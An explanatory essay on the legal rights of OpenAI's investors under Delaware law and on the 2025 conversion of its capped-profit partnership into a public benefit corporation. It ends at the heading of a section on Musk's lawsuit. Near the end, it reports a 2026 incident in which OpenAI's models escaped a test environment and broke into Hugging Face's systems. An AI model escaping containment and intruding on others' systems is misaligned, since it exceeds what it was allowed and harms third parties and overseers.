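A limited partner can sue on the partnership's behalf for a wrong done to the partnership if the general partner has refused to sue or is unlikely to agree to, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 17-1001 — Right to bring action* (2026). Any money recovered in such a derivative suit goes to the partnership. This was a serious drawback for an OpenAI investor, because the board could then have reinvested the money. Counsel Stack's *§ 17-1002* (2026) also requires the plaintiff to have been a partner both when the events happened and when it sued. Employees held their interests through Aestas, so they might not have qualified.

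The most drastic remedy is dissolution. A partner can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve a partnership when it is "not reasonably practicable" to run the business in line with the agreement. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 17. Limited Partnerships, Subchapter VIII. Dissolution*, the partnership's assets go first to creditors and then to partners until their contributions are repaid. Partners then share the rest. First-round investors would therefore have recovered their money before anyone took a profit, unless the partnership agreement changed that order. OpenAI must have changed at least the last step to allow for the caps.

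| Right | Section for partnerships | Section for LLCs | Can the agreement narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments while the business continues | 17-601 | 18-601 | Yes, the right exists only if the agreement creates it |
| A creditor's remedies for a payment already due | 17-606 | 18-606 | Yes |
| Information | 17-305 | 18-305 | Yes |
| Derivative suit | 17-1001 | 18-1001 | The section has no opt-out wording, but the agreement can remove the duties an investor would sue over |
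| Judicial dissolution | 17-802 | 18-802 | The section has no opt-out wording, but courts may enforce a waiver |
| Implied covenant | 17-1101 | 18-1101 | No |

In *R & R Capital v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms* (2008), the Court of Chancery enforced a clause in which members of an LLC gave up their right to seek dissolution. A court might well enforce such a waiver against limited partners too. Whether OpenAI's investors signed one is unknown.

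OpenAI's move from a partnership to LLCs in January 2023 made little difference to these rights. Like the partnership act, the LLC act has a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract (Casemine, *Del. Code tit. 6 § 18-1101*). Its derivative suit rule, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 18. Limited Liability Company Act, Subchapter X. Derivative Actions*, is almost word for word the partnership rule, with "member" in place of "limited partner".

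### How courts apply the implied covenant

The implied covenant is much narrower than a general rule against unfairness. A judge first checks whether the contract already covers the dispute. If it does, the judge applies the contract, however harsh the result. If it doesn't, the judge asks what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought about the problem when they signed.

*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how narrow the implied covenant of good faith is. After Joseph Nemec and Gerd Wittkemper retired from the consulting firm Booz Allen, they could make the firm buy their shares for a limited period. After that, the firm had the right to buy the shares back. In November 2007 Carlyle, a private equity group, offered $2.54 billion for the firm's government business. Booz Allen bought out the two men before the sale, at a much lower price than they would have received afterwards. Justices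 Steele, Holland and Ridgely ruled for Booz Allen because it had exercised an express contractual right. The other two judges on Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2010) explains that the contract authorised both the timing and the price, so the majority saw no gap in it for the covenant to fill.

An investor did better in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP* (2017). Regency, a pipeline partnership, had agreed to merge with another partnership, and the two partnerships' general partners had the same owner. Regency's agreement protected such a deal from legal challenge if an independent committee or the outside investors approved it. Adrian Dieckman, an investor, alleged that Regency's general partner had misled investors before their vote and put someone with ties to an affiliated company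 on the committee.

The trial court dismissed Dieckman's claim, but the Supreme Court reversed. It used the implied covenant to fill a gap in the agreement and protect the parties' "reasonable expectations", a phrase that McCarter & English quote. The argument is that nobody would agree to an approval process if the other side could win approval by deception. The ruling let the case continue but did not establish that Dieckman's allegations were true.

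The long lawsuit over Boardwalk, another pipeline partnership, shows what can happen even when investors prove a breach. Loews Corporation controlled Boardwalk's general partner, which could buy out all the public investors if a lawyer gave an opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to reduce the maximum rates it could charge. In 2018, after a federal regulator proposed new tax rules, Loews obtained the opinion and the general partner bought the investors out for about $1.5 billion. Boardwalk's own executives had expected the rules to have little effect on its rates. Hours after the deal closed, the regulator issued final rules that had no ascertainable effect on those rates.

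The trial court found that the lawyers had written the opinion in bad faith to get the result Loews wanted, and awarded investors about $690 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2022. The agreement protected the general partner from paying damages unless it had acted in bad faith, and conclusively presumed good faith if it had relied on professional advice. The general partner met that condition by relying on a second law firm's advice that the opinion was acceptable.

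In a further appeal, Traynor (2025), writing for the majority in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, held that the general partner had broken the agreement but owed investors no money, even if the damages were renamed an equitable remedy. The court revived a claim that Loews, the parent, had wrongfully interfered with the contract. It didn't need to decide the implied covenant claim because the investors had already proved an ordinary breach. Some judges dissented, and the claim against Loews went back to the trial court (Morris James, *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, 2026).

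OpenAI's freedom to withhold payouts resembles Booz Allen's right to buy back shares, because it is a written power that OpenAI could use against the investor. An investor would have had a better case if OpenAI had promised a fair process and then rigged it, as Dieckman alleged in a separate case. But the only such process in OpenAI's 2019 announcement barred directors with a stake from voting on payouts, and it protected the charity from the investors.

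Partnership agreements often protect the general partner from damages, as the one in the Boardwalk case did. If OpenAI's agreement had such a clause, an investor could have proved a breach and still collected nothing from OpenAI GP. The investor might then have tried to sue the charity, which was in the same position as Loews in Boardwalk, but the agreement may have protected the charity too.

### If the board never paid anyone

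An investor could not have sued for a distribution, even if OpenAI had become very profitable and reinvested everything for thirty years. Only the agreement could create a right to a distribution, and the term sheet instead let OpenAI reinvest all of its cash without any obligation to the limited partners.

The investor's lawyers would have had to rely mainly on the implied covenant. They could have argued that a cap of 100 times the investment makes no sense unless investors could expect some payment eventually, and that nobody would pay $50 million for a right the other side could postpone forever. Most investors probably did hope to be paid eventually. But OpenAI had warned them that they might never see a return, so it would have been very hard to argue that the contract left a gap on this point for the implied covenant to fill.

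A recent case against Johnson & Johnson makes the argument harder still. Former shareholders of Auris Health, which Johnson & Johnson had bought, sued over payments that depended on the business reaching certain milestones. They won more than $1 billion at trial, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Explains the Limits of the Implied Covenant*. *Regulatory Shift Was Foreseeable* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the part of the judgment that relied on the implied covenant, because the parties could have foreseen the regulatory change at issue. It is much easier to foresee that a board might never pay its investors than that a regulator might change its approach.

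The investor would have had a better chance if it could prove that the board was withholding money for a dishonest reason, for example to push down the price of interests that the directors' friends were buying. It could also have objected if OpenAI had spent the money on something unrelated to research and development, since the reinvestment clause didn't cover that. A court would have been very unlikely to dissolve the partnership for reinvesting its profits, because the partnership agreement allowed it to do so.

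The unpublished agreement might still have entitled investors to cash to cover their taxes. A partnership normally pays no income tax. Its partners pay tax on their shares of the profit, whether or not they receive any cash, so partnership agreements often require the general partner to distribute enough to cover the tax. Under such a clause, an investor with a $100 million share of taxable profit and a 30 per cent tax rate could have demanded $30 million. The reinvestment clause in OpenAI's term sheet has no exception for tax distributions, but term sheets often leave out this kind of detail.

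### A merger or a gift of the technology

An investor would also have struggled to stop OpenAI from merging with a safety-minded competitor for no payment. The investor could have claimed that the general partner had breached its duties by giving away the partnership's most valuable property, or that deliberately destroying the investment violated the implied covenant. OpenAI would have replied that investors had signed an agreement putting the Charter ahead of their financial stake, and that it had publicly said it was willing to merge even for "zero payouts".

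That defence depends on the board acting honestly. If the directors had chosen the competitor because it had offered them jobs and shares, the mission would have been a pretext, and the mission-first clauses would have helped them little. If the agreement had allowed a merger only with a "value-aligned" organisation, and the board had paid a consultant to certify a plainly reckless company, an investor could have compared the certificate to the lawyers' opinion in the Boardwalk case. Traynor also cites *Gerber v. Enterprise Products Holdings*, a 2013 case in which a general partner violated the implied covenant by relying on an opinion that "did not fulfill its basic function".

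An investor would have found it much harder to challenge an honest board decision than a corrupt one. A judge can tell whether a director took a bribe, but has no good way to decide whether one laboratory's approach to AI safety is better than another's. If the board had studied the safety question seriously and reached a defensible answer, the investor would probably have lost, even if most experts thought the board was wrong.

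Much would have depended on whether investors had a vote. By default, Delaware law requires a partnership to get approval for a merger from limited partners who together hold more than half of the interest in profits. Partners can agree otherwise, and OpenAI had reason to remove the vote, since investors who stood to receive nothing would have been unlikely to approve. Giving the technology away without a merger might not have required a vote.

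An investor that sued before the merger could have asked for an injunction, which a clause barring damages might not have prevented. One that sued afterwards might have been right but unable to collect, like Boardwalk's investors.

Microsoft was in a stronger position than the other investors because it was also a customer and a licensee. If a gift of technology had breached its licence, it could have sued under that contract, in which it had not agreed to treat its money as a donation. Partly for this reason, Microsoft's rights as an investor understate its power.

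### Paying the nonprofit first

An investor's case would have been strongest if OpenAI had started making distributions and paid the charity first. The caps only make sense with some rule about the order of payment, and the announcement promised the nonprofit the "excess". Nothing in the public mission-first clauses lets OpenAI change that order once it has decided to distribute money.

Suppose OpenAI had distributed $1 billion, all of it to the nonprofit, when an investor's share should have been 5 per cent. The investor could have sued for its $50 million directly, without a derivative suit, because the loss was its own. It could also have argued that the money was a debt under section 17-606, and that argument might have avoided a clause that barred only damages. But a court might have rejected it as another attempt to rename a damages claim.

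OpenAI's simplest defence would have been that the charity was entitled to some of the money because it held a capped stake of its own. If that stake ranked alongside the investors' interests, OpenAI could properly have paid the charity about 2 per cent of a distribution while investors received the rest. Only a larger payment to the charity would have raised a problem.

OpenAI could also have argued that the $1 billion payment was a grant for safety research, or a fee for the charity's services, rather than a distribution. A modest grant for real research would probably have fallen under the reinvestment clause. But if OpenAI had transferred the entire year's profit without funding any research, a court could have treated the payment as a distribution, whatever OpenAI called it.

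The directors owed their duties to the charity, and those without a stake decided on payouts, so the people dividing the money effectively worked for one of the recipients. Delaware allows this conflict of interest if the partners agree to it, but their agreement doesn't excuse a breach of the payment terms. Directors who paid the charity first could be breaking the contract even if they honestly believed that doing so was best for humanity.

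The missing terms are the exact order of payment, the rank of the charity's stake and the definition of a distribution. OpenAI may also have kept the power to create new interests that ranked ahead of existing ones. Section 17-302 allows partners to agree to this in advance. If they did, OpenAI could lawfully have issued the charity a senior interest and paid it first.

### Cutting a cap

Khosla Ventures could have received up to $5 billion on its $50 million investment, or 100 times what it put in. If OpenAI had amended the agreement to lower the cap to 20 times the investment, the maximum would have fallen to $1 billion. The firm's rights would have depended almost entirely on who could amend the agreement and how.

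Section 17-302 of the Delaware Code covers amendments to a limited partnership agreement. If the agreement doesn't say how it can be amended, every partner must approve, so Khosla Ventures could have blocked an amendment alone. If the agreement does set out a procedure, the partners must follow it, and that procedure may let the general partner make changes without asking any limited partner. Under the Code, a merger or division of the partnership can also change the terms, so a veto over ordinary amendments might not have been enough to protect an investor.

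Under the most common arrangement, which falls between these extremes, the general partner can make routine changes alone but needs the consent of any investor, or class of investors, whose rights a change would specifically harm. Because OpenAI negotiated each cap individually, its investors had good reason to ask for this protection. With such a clause, cutting a cap without consent would have been a plain breach of contract. The mission-first wording would have been a poor defence, because permission to sacrifice profit for the mission does not obviously allow the board to change how any profit is divided.

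Even a right of consent can fail to protect a minority. In a case about CityMD, an American chain of urgent care clinics, the private equity firm Warburg Pincus held 60 per cent of the parent company and a group of doctors held 17 per cent. The doctors had "tag-along" rights to sell on the same terms as Warburg Pincus. A buyer offered Warburg Pincus all cash but offered the doctors a mix of cash and its own shares. Holders approved an amendment to allow this, using the class vote that the agreement required. When the shares performed badly, some doctors sued, arguing that the implied covenant protected their tag-along right and that they should have been given fuller information before the vote.

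The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in April 2025. Kaplan and Lutz (2026), in *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant*, explain that the court found no gap in the agreement because it already set out how to change the right. The court also would not add a duty of full disclosure that the parties had left out when they waived fiduciary duties. Ervine (2025), in *Del. Supreme Affirms Two Chancery Court M&A Decisions*, reports that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in a brief order.

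The class vote is the main danger for an OpenAI investor in this case. If all the first-round investors voted together and a majority accepted a lower cap, perhaps in return for earlier payment, the rest would have been bound by it. Three investors in the public list held $120 million of the $133 million in first-round money: Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation and the University of Michigan. If votes were weighted by the amount invested, any two of the three could have outvoted everyone else on that list. Even Michigan and either of the others would have had $70 million, just over half the total.

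The hardest case would have been an agreement that let OpenAI GP amend any term by itself. OpenAI would have relied on *Nemec* to argue that investors had expressly given it this power and could not complain when it used it. An investor could have argued convincingly that nobody would have agreed to let OpenAI cut a cap from 100x to 1x the day before a distribution, taking the investor's whole profit. The donation warning would not have settled the question, because investors could accept the risk that OpenAI would fail without agreeing to let it rewrite the deal if it succeeded. A court would probably have looked for some limit on the power, but the result would have been far from certain because Delaware judges are reluctant to rescue investors from their own contracts.

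### An investor who wanted the mission enforced

Some investors might have worried about the opposite problem, that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the mission. Hoffman and Khosla are the most likely to have worried about this, since neither seems to have invested purely for profit. If either had thought OpenAI was rushing out a dangerous product to make money, could they have used the mission-first clauses to stop it?

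An investor would have struggled to enforce these clauses, because OpenAI had written them mainly to protect itself from investors. They allow OpenAI to reinvest its profits and free it from any duty to make money, but they don't require it to reinvest or to avoid making money. Only the clause giving the mission precedence over profit looks like a promise to do something, and it doesn't name any product that OpenAI must withhold or any safety test that it must pass.

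It is also unclear whether OpenAI owed the promise to investors. According to the term sheet, the directors owed duties only to the charity, and OpenAI's announcement described the partnership's main duty as advancing the Charter's aims. Investors were parties to the partnership agreement, so they could have sued over a breach of its terms, even terms meant to benefit someone else. But a statement that appeared only in the announcement was not a contract term. To enforce the rule about conflicted directors, for instance, an investor would first have had to show that it was in the agreement.

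If OpenAI had broken its promise by making too much money, the investor would have been richer, so the investor could not have claimed damages for a loss. The investor would have needed a court order, either stopping a specific action or declaring that OpenAI had to put the mission first. A judge might have enforced a definite rule, such as one barring a director with a financial stake from voting on a payout, but would have been much less willing to decide whether releasing an AI model was good for humanity.

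In theory, an investor could also have asked a court to dissolve OpenAI LP, arguing that it had abandoned its mission so completely that it could no longer operate in line with its agreement. But winning would have broken up the organisation that was supposed to carry out the mission, and might have led to the sale of its technology to the highest bidder.

Delaware's statutory public benefit limited partnership would have given these investors more power. Its managers must balance the partners' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business affects. Partners who together hold at least 2 per cent of the interest in profits can bring a derivative suit to enforce this duty, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 17-1206* (2026). At the $1 billion valuation reported for Khosla Ventures' investment, the firm and Hoffman's foundation would each have had 5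 per cent, and Michigan exactly 2 per cent, before later investors diluted them.

OpenAI could not have chosen this form when it created the partnership in September 2018, because Delaware introduced the form only in August 2019. There is no sign that OpenAI switched later. Its promise to put the mission first was stronger than the statutory promise to balance the mission against profit, but investors had much less power to enforce it.

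Employees who cared about the mission were in an even worse position than investors. They held their units through a separate company, and those who left had to sign a release of claims to keep them. The charity had the clearest right to enforce the mission, but its board controlled the general partner, so the charity would have been suing a company it ran. If the board was at fault, enforcement would have fallen mainly to the state attorneys general, who supervise charities.

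### The dismissal of Altman

Investors came closest to testing their rights in November 2023. On 17 November the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later Reuters reported that some investors were consulting lawyers about their options against the board. They feared large losses if OpenAI collapsed.

Investors would have had a weak case against the board for removing Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Outside investors had moved into OpenAI Global, whose agreement opened with the same warning and mission-first clauses as OpenAI LP's. Nothing public suggests that they had a vote on who should be chief executive. The directors owed their duties to the charity, and choosing who runs a company is among the most ordinary powers of the people who control it. Investors could have complained that the board acted hastily and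 explained itself badly, but the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing does not protect investors from bad management.

The board may even have been prepared to let the company collapse. In an open letter, employees wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the board did say this, it was tactless but a fair summary of the terms, since investors had accepted that they could lose their entire stake for the sake of the mission. To win in court, investors would have needed to show that the board was not really acting for the mission at all, and they had little evidence of that.

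Employees and Microsoft had more effective ways to apply pressure. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal threatened a pending sale of their units. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had licences to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people. The board had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but OpenAI would then have had almost no staff.

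Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. No investor appears to have sued over the dismissal, and after his return investors had little reason to. Microsoft, which had no board seat despite its $13 billion investment, then received a non-voting observer seat.

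## How were the terms changed and ended, and who could object?

Investors got OpenAI to remove the caps by making more than $46 billion in new funding, promised in 2024 and 2025, conditional on a new structure. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced every capped interest with ordinary shares. The charity gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received about a quarter of the company. Almost everyone with a vote on the change stood to gain from it, so it was mainly up to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to object. They allowed the change in return for promises about control and safety.

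### Money with conditions

Once investors had paid, they had only the rights in their contracts with OpenAI, which were very few. OpenAI was free never to pay them anything. But it kept needing more money, and investors could ask for any terms before providing it, so this freedom was worth much less in practice than the contracts suggested.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters had reported the month before that the valuation depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap. OpenAI had two years to do this. According to some press accounts, investors could ask for their money back if it missed the deadline; according to others, their investment would become debt. Either would have been difficult for a company that might lose $5 billion that year.

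OpenAI's next funding round set a shorter deadline for restructuring and a clearer penalty for missing it. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would raise up to $40 billion, mostly from SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. The first $10 billion would come quickly and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025.

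In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". It added that many potential investors had declined because it couldn't offer them traditional equity. OpenAI named none of them and was writing to a regulator whose approval it wanted, but the SoftBank terms make the general claim credible.

The conditions gave OpenAI a deadline and made it very expensive for the charity's board to say no, but they don't prove that investors forced the change on a reluctant company. OpenAI's employees also stood to gain from uncapped shares, and its managers wanted to raise money more easily, so OpenAI may have been happy for investors to insist on the change.

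### The charity nearly lost control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would have run and controlled OpenAI's business in place of the charity. The charity would have received a large shareholding in the PBC, at a value set with the help of independent financial advisers. This would have made it very rich, and it would have spent its money on causes such as health care, education and science.

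OpenAI dropped this part of the plan on 5 May 2025. The business would still become a PBC and drop its caps, but the charity would keep control. OpenAI told California's attorney general that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and talking to his office and that of Delaware's attorney general. It didn't describe the talks, but of those consulted, only the two offices could have sued on the public's behalf to block the plan, so they probably influenced the decision heavily.

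SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December 2025, after a restructuring that freed OpenAI's investors from the caps but left the charity in control. The investors may have cared more about how much they could earn than about who appointed the board. They may also have concluded from the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 that a board that depends on investors' money won't often defy them.

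### OpenAI's reasons for dropping the caps

OpenAI mainly argued that it could no longer compete under the old structure. In its letter, OpenAI pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, Google had committed $75 billion, and Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, it argued, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead. OpenAI had made much the same case for creating the capped partnership in 2019, citing smaller sums.

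This is a good argument for raising money, but it supports removing the caps only if the caps kept investors away. The complexity of the structure may have been as much of an obstacle. By 2025 a new investor had to value a claim with its own ceiling, alongside older claims whose different ceilings might be rising, in a company that had no obligation to pay anyone. OpenAI could have simplified the structure and kept a limit, for example by giving everyone the same kind of share with the same cap. It did not explain in the letter why that wouldn't have worked.

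Altman gave a different reason in his 5 May letter to employees. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He had a point, since a cap matters most if one company captures most of the gains from AGI, and competition makes that less likely. But if competition was going to keep OpenAI's profits modest, the caps would rarely have taken effect, and investors would have lost little by accepting them. Any investors who insisted on removing the caps presumably thought their returns might reach them.

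OpenAI's last argument was that the charity would get "more immediate access to capital" by swapping its old interests for shares. Under the caps, the charity might have waited decades for a residual and never received it. This is probably OpenAI's best reason, though its strength depends on what the charity received in exchange.

### What replaced the residual

When the recapitalisation closed, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI valued this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent. They all own the same type of stock, which has no cap.

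The old and new terms are hard to compare because they pay the charity in different circumstances. The table below uses Schizer's total of $275 billion for all the capped claims and assumes that the charity's own capped stake of $6.08 billion ranked equally with the others. It holds the caps fixed and ignores dilution and the warrant (a right to more shares later).

| Total OpenAI pays out to its owners | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26 per cent |
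|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity does much better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, and much worse if it becomes the most valuable company in history, which is the possibility OpenAI cited in 2019 to justify the caps. A cautious charity might still prefer the shares, because it can sell them and spend the money now, whereas it would have received the residual only after the board decided to pay out hundreds of billions of dollars.

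The caps were also no longer fixed by then, because the 2023 terms let them grow by 20 per cent a year. If every capped claim had grown at that rate for ten years before OpenAI paid anyone, the charity would have done better under the old terms only if the total exceeded about $2.25 trillion. OpenAI had therefore given away a good part of the residual's value before it abolished the residual. Critics who compare the new shares with the 2019 promise are right about the charity's overall loss, but they attribute too much of it to the changes of October 2025.

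The warrant gives the Foundation back some of the claim on very high returns that it lost. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity", and the amount will increase with the share price above that level. A tenfold rise is about 17 per cent a year, and would value the company at $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

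OpenAI's explanation of the warrant does not give the number of shares, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the residual the warrant replaces. OpenAI describes the test as the share price at expiration, so the Foundation would apparently get nothing extra if the price rose to twelve times its starting level by the tenth year but fell back to nine times before the warrant expired.

OpenAI wrote that the stake and the warrant positioned the Foundation to be its "single largest long-term beneficiary". Microsoft held slightly more of the company at closing, so this will be true only if the warrant pays out or Microsoft's stake shrinks faster than the Foundation's.

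Musk's bid of February 2025 is one of the few outside figures that can help judge whether 26 per cent was a fair share for the charity. He and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant anyway because the charity would keep control. The charity did keep control, and its shares ended up worth a third more than the bid, largely because OpenAI's valuation had risen. At the time of the bid, OpenAI's most recent valuation was $157 billion, so Musk was offering the equivalent of 62 per cent of the company. Part of that would have been the price of control, and Musk may never have meant to go through with the purchase, so the comparison can't settle what a fair share would have been.

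### What replaced the mission-first clauses

Directors of an ordinary company work for its shareholders, but directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's public benefit, which here is OpenAI's mission. The law doesn't set how much weight each gets, so a board can favour the mission heavily, but it must still consider the shareholders. Under the old clauses, the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

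Decisions about safety and security are a large exception. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office signed with the charity on 27 October, requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not shareholders' financial interests. For these decisions, the new rule is at least as strict as the old one, because the 2018 term sheet put the mission ahead of profit but did not forbid anyone to consider profit.

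Suppose OpenAI has a product that would earn $500 million a year. If the directors think it could help someone build a weapon, they must ignore the money when deciding whether to release it. If they think it is safe but would do more for humanity if OpenAI gave it away in poor countries, they have to weigh that benefit against the shareholders' interest in the $500 million. Under the old terms, the mission would have come first in both cases.

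A lot depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", and the agreement doesn't define the phrase. Releasing a new model presumably counts. It's unclear whether buying more computing power to train it, setting a launch date to beat a competitor or signing a contract with an army would count too.

| | Until October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' and employees' returns | Stop at each holder's cap | No limit |
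| The charity's economic interest | A capped stake and the residual | 26 per cent of the shares at closing, and a warrant |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | Directors balance them, but only the mission counts for safety and security |
| How the charity controls the business | Through the general partner, and later the manager | Through Class N shares, which only the charity holds |
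| The Charter | Investors and employees agreed that it came before their financial stake | The PBC publishes it as the principles for carrying out the mission |

The Class N shares replace the general partner as the charity's means of control. They let the charity's board appoint every director of the PBC and remove any of them. The PBC also needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors. The last requirement keeps new shares from diluting the charity's control.

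Investors have gained some legal power too. In an unlisted PBC, shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent can sue to enforce the balancing duty, a right that OpenAI LP's investors don't appear to have had. In theory, they could sue if they thought OpenAI was neglecting either its mission or their own interests.

### Who could object?

The amendment terms aren't public, so outsiders don't know exactly whose consent OpenAI needed to change the contracts. But investors and employees, whose consent might have mattered, had little reason to refuse, because the change removed the cap on their returns. They could still disagree about how many shares each of them got, especially if their old caps differed.

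The charity had the most to lose. OpenAI says the charity's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The directors owed their duties to the charity, but they were also responsible for a business that would have lost up to $20 billion of funding if they had refused. They may well have concluded that the charity was better off with a quarter of a well-funded company than with a residual in a struggling one. That would have been reasonable, but it also meant nobody inside OpenAI was arguing to keep the residual.

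A charity has no shareholders who can sue its board for making a bad deal, and its intended beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, generally can't sue either. American states therefore make their attorneys general responsible for holding charity boards to account. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI had its headquarters and held charitable assets there.

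A private person can sometimes sue in an attorney general's name, as a "relator", if the attorney general agrees. Musk applied to do this in California, and the attorney general's office refused in April 2025. Others could only urge the two offices to act. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned the California office on 9 April, and the open letter *Not for Private Gain* similarly urged both to act later that month.

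### What the attorneys general secured

California agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, and Delaware issued a separate statement of no objection. The two documents largely match, and Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that grew out of the open letter, counts 20 concessions in them. Nearly all the concessions concern control, safety or disclosure. The California agreement does not mention the return caps, and on money it relies mostly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was fair or reasonable to the charity from a financial point of view.

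Besides the rule on safety decisions, the most important concessions concern the charity's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings. At least one other director also had to leave the PBC's board within a year and serve only on the charity's.

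The charity can use the PBC's staff, technology and other resources for free, as far as it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Some of the protections are weaker than they appear. The charity must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general could use that time to study the proposal, with experts at the charity's expense, but would have to go to court to stop it. The agreement also leaves the board free to give up the charity's Class N shares altogether.

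Only the attorney general and the charity are parties to the agreement, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute between them. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise can complain to the attorney general's office but probably can't enforce the promise. The office's decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information, so the office could still take other action if OpenAI didn't.

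### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The April 2025 petitioners argued that the charity had failed to protect its assets and had broken the conditions of its tax exemption. They wanted California to stop the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the charity's assets were mainly its capped stake and residual in the for-profit business, and that it had never diverted either to private use. It said that paying employees with a share of future profits was how it recruited people to carry out the mission.

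OpenAI also accused the petitioners of "factual misconceptions", notably the idea that the charity would lose control. This was a bit unfair, because the petition described the plan as it stood at the time, and OpenAI reversed its decision on control nearly four weeks after they wrote it.

OpenAI argued that its structure was normal by comparing itself to Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports OpenAI's point that a charity can own a business and work with commercial partners. It has little relevance to the caps, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company and has no outside investors to share the profits with. In the letter, OpenAI described at length what the charity would gain from its new shares, but hardly discussed what it would lose if OpenAI became valuable enough to exceed the caps.

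In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but acknowledged one real benefit: the Foundation by then held a stake worth close to $200 billion and could start spending money much sooner. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be between 23 and 24 per cent of the company, so new shares had probably already diluted the original 26 per cent a little.

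The campaign complained that the Foundation was spending too slowly. In March the Foundation had said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.5 per cent of its stake. A private foundation would have to spend 5 per cent, or around $10 billion. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that month and still had no chief executive. This weakens OpenAI's argument that the shares would give the charity quicker access to money, though less than a year is a short time to judge an organisation that had to start hiring from scratch.

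Most of the update is about whether the charity really oversees the company. Of the 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rated 13 as met or presumably met and three as potentially broken, and was unsure or had mixed views about the other four. The 13 favorable ratings rely heavily on assumption because OpenAI hasn't published several of the contracts involved.

The strongest evidence that oversight works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that it had its own staff.

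The campaign's main example of a possible breach is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July, three days after the models crashed an internal server.

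The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule on safety decisions, which concerns what directors may consider. Directors could follow the rule perfectly and still make bad decisions, or never hear about a problem that engineers had decided to handle themselves. Showing a breach would require knowing whether the directors were involved and whether they thought about money, and public records don't show either. This is partly a problem with the rule itself, because it depends on directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely check.

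The two boards were also almost identical. By September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI still had not moved a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its published list of the Foundation's directors, but the page still lists only Kolter as serving exclusively on that board. The page may be out of date, but if it isn't, OpenAI has missed one of the few terms in the agreement that anyone can check by date.

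### Musk's lawsuit

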